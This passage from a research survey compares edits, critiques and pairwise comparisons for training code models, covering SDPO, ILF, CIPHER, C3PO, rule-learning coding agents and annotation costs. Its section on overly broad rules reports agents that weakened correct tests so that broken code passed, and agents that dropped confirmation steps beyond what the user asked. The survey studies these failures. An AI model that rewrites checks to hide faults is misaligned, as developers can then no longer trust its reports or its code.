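Feedback can also be too vague to locate the mistake. In one agent task, the model invented a customer's details, and the only feedback it got was that no such user existed. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) summarises what happened later in the task and uses the summary as feedback on each earlier turn. This matched or beat GRPO with an eighth as many attempts. A human critic who has seen the whole outcome could write such a summary.

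Wrong critiques are more dangerous because they can produce a strong signal. Suppose a person misreads the task and writes that `sum_three_smallest_nums` should ignore repeated numbers. If this raises the probability of `set` from 0.01 to 0.60, SDPO trains the model towards `set` just as it would towards a correct fix. The SDPO loss doesn't use test results, so it would not prevent this. ILF would discard the resulting program if it failed the tests, and Song and colleagues' method would give it a negative weight. An SDPO user with tests can get similar protection by dropping any critique that doesn't raise the model's pass rate when added to the prompt.

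No such check exists for critiques about style or other qualities that tests don't measure. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated replies, such as a sudden arithmetic question, produced almost no update. But they warn that SDPO can't distinguish well-meant replies from attempts to manipulate the model. When they reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 replies, the model quickly reversed its style, so a series of bad critiques could undo what the model had learned from good ones.

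## Applying one correction to many other tasks

How much fifty corrections improve a code model depends on how many other tasks each one affects. Suppose (with invented figures) that the fault in `sum_three_smallest_nums` is relevant to 4% of new tasks. If the correction raises the pass rate on those tasks from 30% to 60%, overall pass@1 rises by 1.2 points. But if it also lowers the pass rate on the other 96% from 30% to 27%, that subtracts 2.9 points, for a net loss of about 1.7 points.

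Training only on the corrected task leaves this spread to chance. A developer can instead extend a correction deliberately:

1. State the general rule behind it.
2. Find or generate other prompts to which the rule applies.
3. Have a model write outputs that follow the rule.
4. Train on those outputs.

Developers can also stop after the first step and keep the rule in the prompt. Neither route takes much more human time. But the rule usually comes from a language model, so one misreading of the correction can spoil every generated example. The labels that LILO derives from a message carry the same risk.

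### Two rules that fit the same correction

The fix to `sum_three_smallest_nums` could come from at least two rules, "check the sign condition in the specification" and "drop values not above zero". These rules give different results on other tasks.

| Task | Input | Check the sign condition | Drop values not above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the positive numbers | [-2, 3, 5] | 15 | 15 |
| Add the three smallest numbers | [-5, 0, 1, 2, 3] | -4 | 6 (wrong) |
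| Find the largest number | [-3, -1] | -1 | error |
| Count the negative numbers | [-5, 0, 1] | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| Find the smallest non-negative number | [-2, 0, 4] | 0 | 4 (wrong) |

The bad rule is the more literal reading of the edit, whose inserted line contains only `x > 0`. It is also the literal reading of the critique's sentence "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." The rest of the critique helps more because it contrasts the three smallest numbers with the three smallest positive numbers, which connects the fault to the word "positive" in the task.

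A pairwise comparison records which program the annotator preferred, but not the rule behind the preference. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places preference training at the far end of a "compression spectrum", where a verbal judgement becomes a single number. An annotator who prefers the fixed function may care about the sign condition, dislike negative numbers, want the caller's list left in its original order, like list comprehensions, or prefer longer code. The comparison is consistent with all of these explanations, and with DPO, which one the model learns depends on which features its weights can most easily use to separate the two programs.

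The developer can test these explanations with a second comparison that shows the same two programs but removes the word "positive" from the task, which makes the original function correct. If the annotator now prefers the original, the other four explanations fail, since they predict a preference for the filtered version on both tasks. Training on both pairs teaches the model that the preference depends on the specification. A developer with unit tests could label the second pair without asking anyone.

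### Inferring rules from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed a way to infer written rules from edits. This is earlier work on summaries and emails, not code. Their algorithm, CIPHER, leaves the model's weights unchanged and does the following for each new document:

1. It represents the document as a vector and retrieves the $k$ past documents with the most similar vectors.
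2. A language model merges the rules stored with those documents into one.
3. The writing model produces its text with the merged rule in the prompt, and the user edits the result.
4. If the edit distance exceeds a threshold, a language model writes a new rule to explain the edit. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the rule it just used.

The threshold matters because a language model tends to infer that the user has no preferences when a text has almost no edits.

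GPT-4 played both the writer and the user. In the tasks, which Misra and colleagues later adapted for fine-tuning, the user's hidden preferences depend on the type of document. The scores below are the total edit distance in tokens over 200 rounds, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One rule for all documents, from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
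| One rule for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER with five similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third on summaries and two thirds on emails. Gao and colleagues' headline figure for emails, 73%, comes from the best of four variants. On summaries, using a single rule for all documents increased editing by 20% compared with no learning, even when the model updated the rule every round. The rule probably made the model use one style, which the user then had to undo on the other types of document.

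CIPHER's rules were often wrong too. On summaries, the merged rule was closest to the correct type's preferences in 48% of rounds, compared with 20% for guessing. In a small check, three people changed an average of 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in summaries written with the true preferences. But the researchers told these people which preferences to apply, so the check doesn't show whether CIPHER can infer a person's own preferences.

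Two hundred edits is close to the budget considered here, so the result is more relevant than most. Retrieval by similarity could work for a team whose style differs between, say, test files and production code, but it looks less suitable for bugs. The documents most similar to the prompt for `sum_three_smallest_nums` would be other tasks about adding small numbers, including the one without the word "positive", where applying the rule literally does harm. A task about finding the first positive reading in a sensor log needs the rule but might look too different for CIPHER to retrieve it.

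### Spreading verbal feedback over generated prompts

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, start from a sentence of feedback and change the model's weights. Their experiments covered general chat, although one piece of feedback concerned Python: answer specific coding questions with only a code snippet. Their method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), uses three sets of prompts:

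- In-scope prompts are ones to which the feedback applies, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- Near-scope prompts look related but should not trigger the feedback, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular.
- Out-of-scope prompts are unrelated, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.

GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the out-of-scope ones come from an existing dataset. The model that received the feedback answers every prompt. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback, which gives preference pairs with the revision as the preferred answer. Training minimises

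$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}}).$$

The two SFT terms train the model to keep giving its old answers where the feedback doesn't apply, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their strength.

Stephan and colleagues also worked out what the DPO term aims for. Let $\pi^-$ be the distribution of original answers and $\pi^+$ the distribution of revisions. With $\pi^-$ as the reference model, the optimum is

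$$\pi^*(y \mid t) \propto \pi^-(y \mid t)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid t)}{\pi^-(y \mid t)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is $\pi^+$, which is also the target of SFT on the revisions. At $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that revision makes 10 times as likely has its probability multiplied by 100 before normalisation, so a small $\beta$ exaggerates the feedback. The derivation treats the two answers in a pair as independent, which is a poor approximation for code when a revision changes one line of the original.

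The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct separately on each of 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. They used simple rules or GPT-4 to score, from -1 to 1, how much better each new answer followed the feedback than the old one. The last column averages the absolute value of this score over near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so lower is better.

| Method | Follows feedback in scope | Changes elsewhere |
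|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| SFT on revisions | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| SFT on revisions and unchanged answers | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

DPO without the SFT terms changed behaviour more outside the feedback's scope than within it. With the unchanged answers added, the out-of-scope changes fell sharply and in-scope performance also improved a lot. Putting the feedback in the prompt gave the best in-scope score but changed out-of-scope behaviour almost as much as DPO alone, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the feedback only where relevant. A current model would probably judge relevance better than this 2023 model.

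For the sign rule, an in-scope prompt could be to multiply the negative numbers in a list, and a near-scope prompt could be to add the three smallest numbers. With code, preserving the model's old answers also preserves its old bugs, so a developer should keep only old programs that pass tests, and test the revised ones too. Since GPT-4 generated the prompts, a person or a model would have to write those tests.

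The experiment used 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts per piece of feedback. Fifty corrections would need 96,000 prompts, or fewer if they shared the out-of-scope ones. Stephan and colleagues also trained separate sets of added weights for two pieces of feedback and summed them. This caused almost no loss across ten such pairs, but they did not try summing anywhere near fifty sets.

### Stated rules for coding agents

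Two projects from 2026 give stated rules to coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands, without changing the models' weights. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a system that turns accepted code-review comments into rules only when they identify a general class of mistake. Each rule has a scope, a constraint and a reason. For the sign rule, the scope would be functions whose specification restricts values by sign, and the constraint would be to apply exactly that restriction.

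*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds automatic checks. After a user corrects the agent, a language model extracts the requested behaviour, with its conditions and exceptions, and decides whether this rule should persist. Where possible, the system also prepares a check for the rule. To test the check, it generates examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside its scope, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the intended labels. The system activates the check only if these labels match the intended ones and the check gives the right result on every example. In later tasks, a failed check can block an action or make the agent revise its work.

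The researchers first tested such rules on 19 tasks drawn from one developer's past corrections. Across six models, agents met 31.6% of the applicable preferences without rules and 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt. Selecting only the relevant rules gave 54.0%, so irrelevant rules were not the main obstacle. Giving the rules explicit scopes and checking the agent's work against them raised the figure to 70.1%. Agents often repeated a rule in their plans and then failed to follow it.

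Most of these preferences concerned cleanup, workflow and style. A separate experiment on SWE-Together, a benchmark of interactive coding sessions, tests more directly whether corrections improve code. The system learned from simulated users' feedback on 60 tasks, and the researchers then tested it on 49 others. Quality scores measured before any user feedback on the new tasks rose from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains are small, and part of them may come from the extra computation spent on checking, which Zhou and colleagues didn't equalise.

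### How rules become too broad

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes two points at which a rule can overgeneralise. Let $S_H$ be the situations in which the original interaction justifies a behaviour, and $S_m$ the situations that the written rule covers. A rule overgeneralises at write time if $S_m$ includes situations outside $S_H$, as "drop values not above zero" does. It overgeneralises at read time if the model applies it outside $S_m$. If the stored rule covers only specifications that mention positive numbers and the model still filters every list, rewriting the rule may not help.

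In one experiment, five Claude models wrote notes after a user told them to stop asking for confirmation during a minor coding task. A language model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction.

In another experiment, the agents updated outdated tests for correct code over ten sessions and wrote notes on the procedure. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken. In 82% of runs with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of runs without any memory and under 1% with transcripts of the original sessions instead of notes. All five models did worse with notes than with transcripts, so condensing experience into a short rule can remove the context that shows when the rule applies.

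### Testing for overgeneralisation

Even when the rules can be read, the model still has to be tested on how it applies them. In Kaiqu Liang and colleagues' confirmation experiments, how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely. The most direct test pairs held-out tasks where the rule should apply with similar ones where it should not. For the sign rule, one pair would be "add the two smallest positive numbers" and "add the two smallest numbers", with negative values in the tests for both. A model that passes only the first has overgeneralised, and one that passes only the second has failed to use the correction.

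A test of whether a model applies one correction to other tasks has to make the model write programs, not just choose between them. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of 1,227 pairs of situations outside code, tests both choosing and writing replies. Models often chose the appropriate reply, but when they wrote the replies themselves, they applied the preference in both situations in a pair.

The scoring should also ignore harmless uses of the rule. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) counts a preference as misused only when it controls part of a decision outside its valid scope, so an unnecessary `x > 0` filter is not a failure if the specification guarantees positive inputs. Unit tests apply this distinction automatically. They also avoid a bias reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where automatic judges favoured answers based on stored user information more often than the users did.

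Some of the tasks should contain code that is already correct. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports that coding agents working alone usually edited the code changes they were asked to review, even those without defects. A developer therefore needs to test the agent on the same tasks before and after applying the correction, or its existing tendency to edit will look like overgeneralisation.

A model can also apply a rule to too few tasks. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), another study outside code, models did better on a stated preference than on preferences they had to infer from it. The test set for the sign rule should therefore include tasks that look nothing like the original, such as finding the first positive reading in a sensor log.

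Abilities unrelated to the correction need a separate test. Stephan and colleagues measure change on other tasks only by how far answers follow the feedback, so their measure could miss a general decline in Python ability. A developer can compare pass@1 on a benchmark such as HumanEval before and after training, but failing three more of its 164 problems lowers the score by only 1.8 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise. It helps to sample several programs per problem and read the new failures. If those programs contain filters that nobody asked for, the correction is probably the cause.

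## Results at equal numbers of judgements and equal human time

The ILF experiment on code compared critiques with edits but had no group trained on pairwise comparisons. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues report a second experiment that did include pairwise comparisons, although the task was summarising Reddit posts. The models date from 2022 or earlier, but the second experiment is still the closest thing to a direct test.

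### Three kinds of feedback on the same posts

For each post, FeedME, an instruction-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, generated three summaries. An annotator picked the better of two, wrote a critique of the third summary's most important shortcoming, and then wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens. The same person did all three tasks for a post, so differences in annotator skill can't explain differences between the three kinds of feedback.

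The ideal summary is only a rough substitute for an edit, because the annotators could reuse parts of the model's summaries but didn't have to. It is closer to what Metz and colleagues call a demonstration. In the code experiment, repairs of the model's own programs worked much better than independent reference solutions, so real edits might have worked better than ideal summaries here too.

Chen and colleagues trained models on 100, 1,000 and 5,000 posts. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the ideal summaries, and separately on refinements that FeedME wrote from the critiques (ILF). They also trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 FeedME summaries. As a control, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on FeedME's original summaries, without human feedback. People then ranked the outputs for 698 test posts. The scores below show how often each method's summary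 beat a human-written one after training on 5,000 posts. Their standard errors are 1.6 to 1.9 points.

| Method | Human feedback | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeedME, one summary | None | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on FeedME's summaries | None | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on ideal summaries | Ideal summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| ILF | Critiques | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Best of 64 from FeedME | Comparisons | Highest | 45.1% |
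| Best of 64 from the ILF model | Critiques and comparisons | – | 50.8% |

Best-of-64 with FeedME beat every fine-tuned model at all three sizes. Using the reward model to choose among the ILF model's summaries worked even better, and people preferred the results to human-written summaries about half the time. Critiques and comparisons therefore seem to help in different ways, although this combination also used twice as many judgements.

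The evidence that critiques beat ideal summaries is much weaker. ILF was ahead at every size, but its lead at 5,000 was only 2.4 points, about one standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. The lead shrank to 0.6 points in the second evaluation, where people ranked the same summaries alongside different competitors.

In the control, fine-tuning GPT-3 on FeedME's own summaries raised the score from 22.5% to 27.3% without any human feedback. ILF beat FeedME by 8.8 points, so at most about 4 of those points came from the critiques and the refinements based on them.

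### The extra computation in best-of-64

Best-of-64 generates 64 summaries for every request, while the ILF model generates one. With only one summary per request, the reward model would have nothing to choose between, and the comparison method's result would drop to FeedME's 22.5%. At 5,000 samples, critiques therefore beat comparisons when both methods generate one summary per request, but lose when the comparison method can generate 64. A fairer test would have used the comparisons to train the model itself, either with DPO or by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the summaries that the reward model picked.

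At 100 samples, the size closest to the budget considered here, FeedME without further training beat all the fine-tuned models. ILF only tied with the control. The reward model predicted people's choices 53.4% of the time (standard error 2.2 points), which is barely better than guessing. Best-of-64 still came first, but probably more because it started from FeedME than because of the 100 comparisons.

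The reward model's accuracy rose to 67.2% with 1,000 comparisons and 73.4% with 5,000. When Chen and colleagues used the 5,000-comparison model to choose among refinements, its choice beat a random one 63.3% of the time. The longest refinement beat a random one 65.0% of the time, so the model may have learned something as simple as a preference for length.

The source of the comparisons mattered too. A reward model trained on 90,000 comparisons from an older summarisation dataset predicted the new annotators' choices with 68.6% accuracy, about the same as one trained on 1,000 of the new comparisons. A developer with a small budget should therefore prefer comparisons of their own model's code, made by people whose judgement they want it to follow, over a much larger public dataset.

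The value of 100 critiques may also depend on who writes them. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers wrote the critiques themselves, and ILF did beat FeedME with 100 of them. The researchers suspect the results differed because the crowdworkers' critiques were more varied, while their own often spelled out what the new summary should include.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether to collect critiques all at once or in rounds of 100, each on the latest model's summaries. The comparison model was trained on the same number of refinements, all from the first round. Continuing to train the same model through two or three rounds made no clear difference, with win rates of 49.4% and 50.9%. Retraining the original GPT-3 on all the refinements won 55.6% of the time with three rounds, but only 48.9% with two. The researchers suggest that continued training makes the model forget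 earlier feedback. If so, a developer who collects corrections in rounds should retrain from the original model each time, but the evidence is weak because retraining helped in only one of the two tests.

### A thousand critiques with revisions

In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 records of general questions and answers. Each record contained a prompt, a response, and a critique and revision of that response written by the same human annotator. A second annotator reviewed every record.

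They fine-tuned models on these records in three ways. The first used only the prompt and the revision, like SFT on edits. The second placed the original response before the revision, and the third also included the critique between them. The trained models followed the same pattern on new prompts, so those trained the third way wrote a response, criticised it and then revised it. The win rates below come from 486 prompts.

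| Comparison | Human judges | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Response and revision vs revision only | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Response, critique and revision vs revision only | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Response, critique and revision vs response and revision | 54.0% | 56.9% |

The critique helped, but less than including the original response did. Either gain could have come from better training or from extra computation, because the models that did better also wrote more text before their final answer.

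Chen and colleagues found the opposite in their second evaluation. A model trained to write a critique and then a refinement scored 26.1%, while one trained to write the refinement directly scored 36.0%. They suggest that writing both was too hard for the model. Jin and colleagues used newer models of up to 40 billion parameters and more detailed critiques, and either could explain why the two studies' results differ.

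Jin and colleagues conclude that models learn more easily from detailed critiques than from pairwise comparisons. They base this on how well their best model did after training on only 1,000 records. GPT-4 preferred the model's revisions of ChatGPT's answers 56.6% of the time after one revision and 65.9% of the time after five. This shows that 1,000 records can be enough to train a useful reviser. To show that critiques are more efficient than comparisons, they would have needed to train the same model on a similar number of comparisons.

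### Side-by-side studies since 2025

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains a code model on edits, critiques and comparisons and then measures whether its programs work. The closest is the web page study by Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, in which comments worked better than comparisons. But that study measured appearance, and it converted every form of feedback into preference pairs before training, which removed much of the difference between an edit and a comparison.

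Wang and colleagues trained one model to write critiques and another to edit responses, using human examples of both. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts that include many coding and maths problems, the original responses scored 85.0, those edited without critiques scored 84.5, and those edited with critiques scored 86.4. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval, editing scored higher without critiques (67.4) than with them (64.4). Critiques may therefore be more useful on difficult tasks, but the differences on Arena Hard are about as large as the margins of error.

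Another test compared two systems using roughly equal computation. Picking the best of 16 responses with a reward model scored 88.5 on Arena Hard. Writing eight responses, then critiquing and editing them before picking the best, scored 91.0 and generated about the same amount of text. Like the results on Reddit summaries, this supports combining the forms of correction. It doesn't show that critiques or edits are better than comparisons, because both systems used the same reward model to pick the final response and the second used tens of thousands of extra human critiques and edits.

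Of these studies, only the web page study accounts for how long people took. *FOSSIL* (2025), which trains agents on language feedback in simulated physical environments, notes that this feedback may cost more than numerical rewards and leaves the trade-off for future work. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) takes a better approach, measuring the average time people took per query and plotting performance against minutes of feedback. Comparisons took longer than simple labels, but after 20 minutes of feedback, the agents trained on comparisons performed considerably better.

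### Minutes, pay and agreement

On Reddit summaries, a comparison took an average of 61.5 seconds, a critique 182.5 seconds and an ideal summary 195.5 seconds. The 5,000 comparisons therefore took about 85 hours and the 5,000 critiques about 250. Best-of-64's lead at equal numbers of judgements would grow if comparisons and critiques were given equal human time.

Critiques were only 7% quicker to write than ideal summaries, and this difference is uncertain. The instructions put the ideal summary last, after annotators had read the post and criticised a summary of it, so writing one without that preparation could take longer. Chen and colleagues also excluded times above seven minutes, which probably lowered the average most for the slower tasks.

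For code, the researchers assume that a critique often takes less work than a repair, because a repair may also involve refactoring, reading documentation and testing. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, since the 27 minutes per sample cover both the critique and the repair. Annotators earned $23 per sample, or about $51 an hour.

A comparison of code may cost nearly as much as a critique with a repair. At $51 an hour, the three labels that Liu and colleagues collected for each pair would cost about $20 instead of $6.10. A single label would cost a third of that but would probably be less accurate.

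Even on short summaries, people often disagreed about which was better. Pairs of annotators agreed on 70% of comparisons, and annotators agreed with the researchers on 81%. If we take the researchers' choices as correct, both figures are consistent with each annotator being right about 82% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. But they come from 17 people labelling only ten posts, so a few unusually easy or hard posts could have shifted both rates.

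### A ten-hour budget

For summaries, ten hours is enough for about 585 comparisons, 197 critiques or 184 ideal summaries. The reward model would then have nearly six times as many judgements as in the 100-sample experiment, while ILF would have only twice as many.

For code, we have to guess how the 27 minutes divide up. If finding the fault takes 10 minutes, writing the critique 5, and writing and testing the repair 12, then a critique alone takes 15 minutes and an edit alone takes 22. Liu and colleagues' annotators took 6.8 minutes to compare two programs for correctness.

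Edits, critiques and comparisons produce different kinds of training data, but we can at least count the examples that help with correctness. For edits and critiques, these are programs that pass the tests, and we assume that every human edit passes. For comparisons, they are pairs with one correct and one incorrect program, which make up 42% of pairs if the model solves the tasks 30% of the time.

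| Correction | Minutes each | Number in ten hours | Useful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, one label | 6.8 | 88 | 37 |
| Comparison, three labels | 20.4 | 29 | 12 |
| Critique, if the refiner succeeds on 61% | 15 | 40 | 24 |
| Critique, if the refiner succeeds on 90% | 15 | 40 | 36 |
| Edit | 22 | 27 | 27 |

In the same human time, critiques produce more correct programs than edits if the refiner's success rate is higher than the time per critique divided by the time per edit, here 15/22 or 68%. The fine-tuned CodeGen refiner succeeded on 61% of tasks, so edits produce slightly more. If critiques of code were only 7% quicker than edits, as critiques were compared with ideal summaries of Reddit posts, the refiner would have to succeed on more than 93%. This comparison leaves out the time needed to train a refiner. Writing the 44 repairs for training would take about 16 hours, so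 a ten-hour project would have to use an existing model that can already apply critiques.

Single-label comparisons produce more useful examples than edits only if the model solves between about 19% and 81% of the tasks. Outside that range, too many pairs contain two wrong programs or two correct ones. On tasks where every attempt fails, like those in the ILF experiment, no pairs are useful. The table also makes comparisons look better than they are, because some of the 37 labels would be wrong, and a developer with tests could find the same pairs without human labels.

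The choice of programs could matter more than the form of correction. Writing both a critique and a repair took 4 minutes at the 10th percentile and 43 at the 90th. Ten hours would cover 150 programs at the faster speed but only 14 at the slower one. The model may learn less from programs that are quick to correct, but nobody seems to have measured how much less.

### A fair test on code

A direct test would start with 500 tasks and one failing program for each. Every program would get an edit, a critique and a comparison, each from a different person, because someone who has just written a critique already knows the fault and would edit the program faster than someone new to it. The researchers would randomly assign which form each annotator uses on each program. Everyone would use all three forms, so that a few fast annotators don't make one form look faster than it is. The software would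 log the time spent on every correction, including any that the researchers later discard.

In the pairwise comparison, the annotator would see the failing program next to another sample from the same model and could answer "both bad". Using the human edit as the second program would be unfair, because the comparison group would benefit from someone else's repair.

The researchers would train copies of one code model on 50, 150 and 500 corrections of each form. They could use SFT for edits and refinements and DPO for comparisons, with the same amount of tuning for each. Every model would write one program per test task. If the researchers allow best-of-N for one form, they should give every model the same number of samples and the same total computation.

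Two controls would show how much the human corrections add. The first would train a model on the code model's own passing programs, since GPT-3 improved at summarization without any human feedback. The second would train a model on refinements written without critiques, to separate what people contribute from what the refiner can do alone.

The researchers should plot the results against both the number of corrections and the logged hours. If critiques do best at 150 corrections but edits do best at 40 hours, the first result applies to teams short of failing programs and the second to teams short of annotators' time.

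The test set must be much larger than the 100 tasks in the ILF experiment. Suppose one method has a pass@1 of about 36% and we want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive. If the two groups are independent and the model makes one attempt per task, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.36 \times 0.64}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}450$$

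tasks. Here $p$ is the pass rate, $d$ is the difference, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. With 100 tasks, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 19 points.

Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. If their results have correlation $\rho$, we multiply $n$ by $1 - \rho$, which gives about 720 tasks at a correlation of 0.5 and 290 at 0.8. After using 500 of MBPP's 974 tasks for training, the researchers would have 474 left, which is enough if the correlation is at least 0.67. Averaging several attempts per task would reduce the number further. But three forms give three pairs of methods to compare, and a simple correction for multiple comparisons raises the required number by about a third.

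More test tasks can't remove the variation between training runs. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which could hide a 5-point effect or create a false one. Averaging five runs per method would reduce this to 1.3 points. Runs that use only 50 or 150 corrections should each draw a different random set, because a few unusually helpful corrections could otherwise determine the result.

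At the times assumed above, the 1,500 corrections would take about 365 hours and cost around $19,000 at the ILF annotators' rate. That is less than half the $40,000 that Chen and colleagues spent on data collection and human evaluation for summaries.
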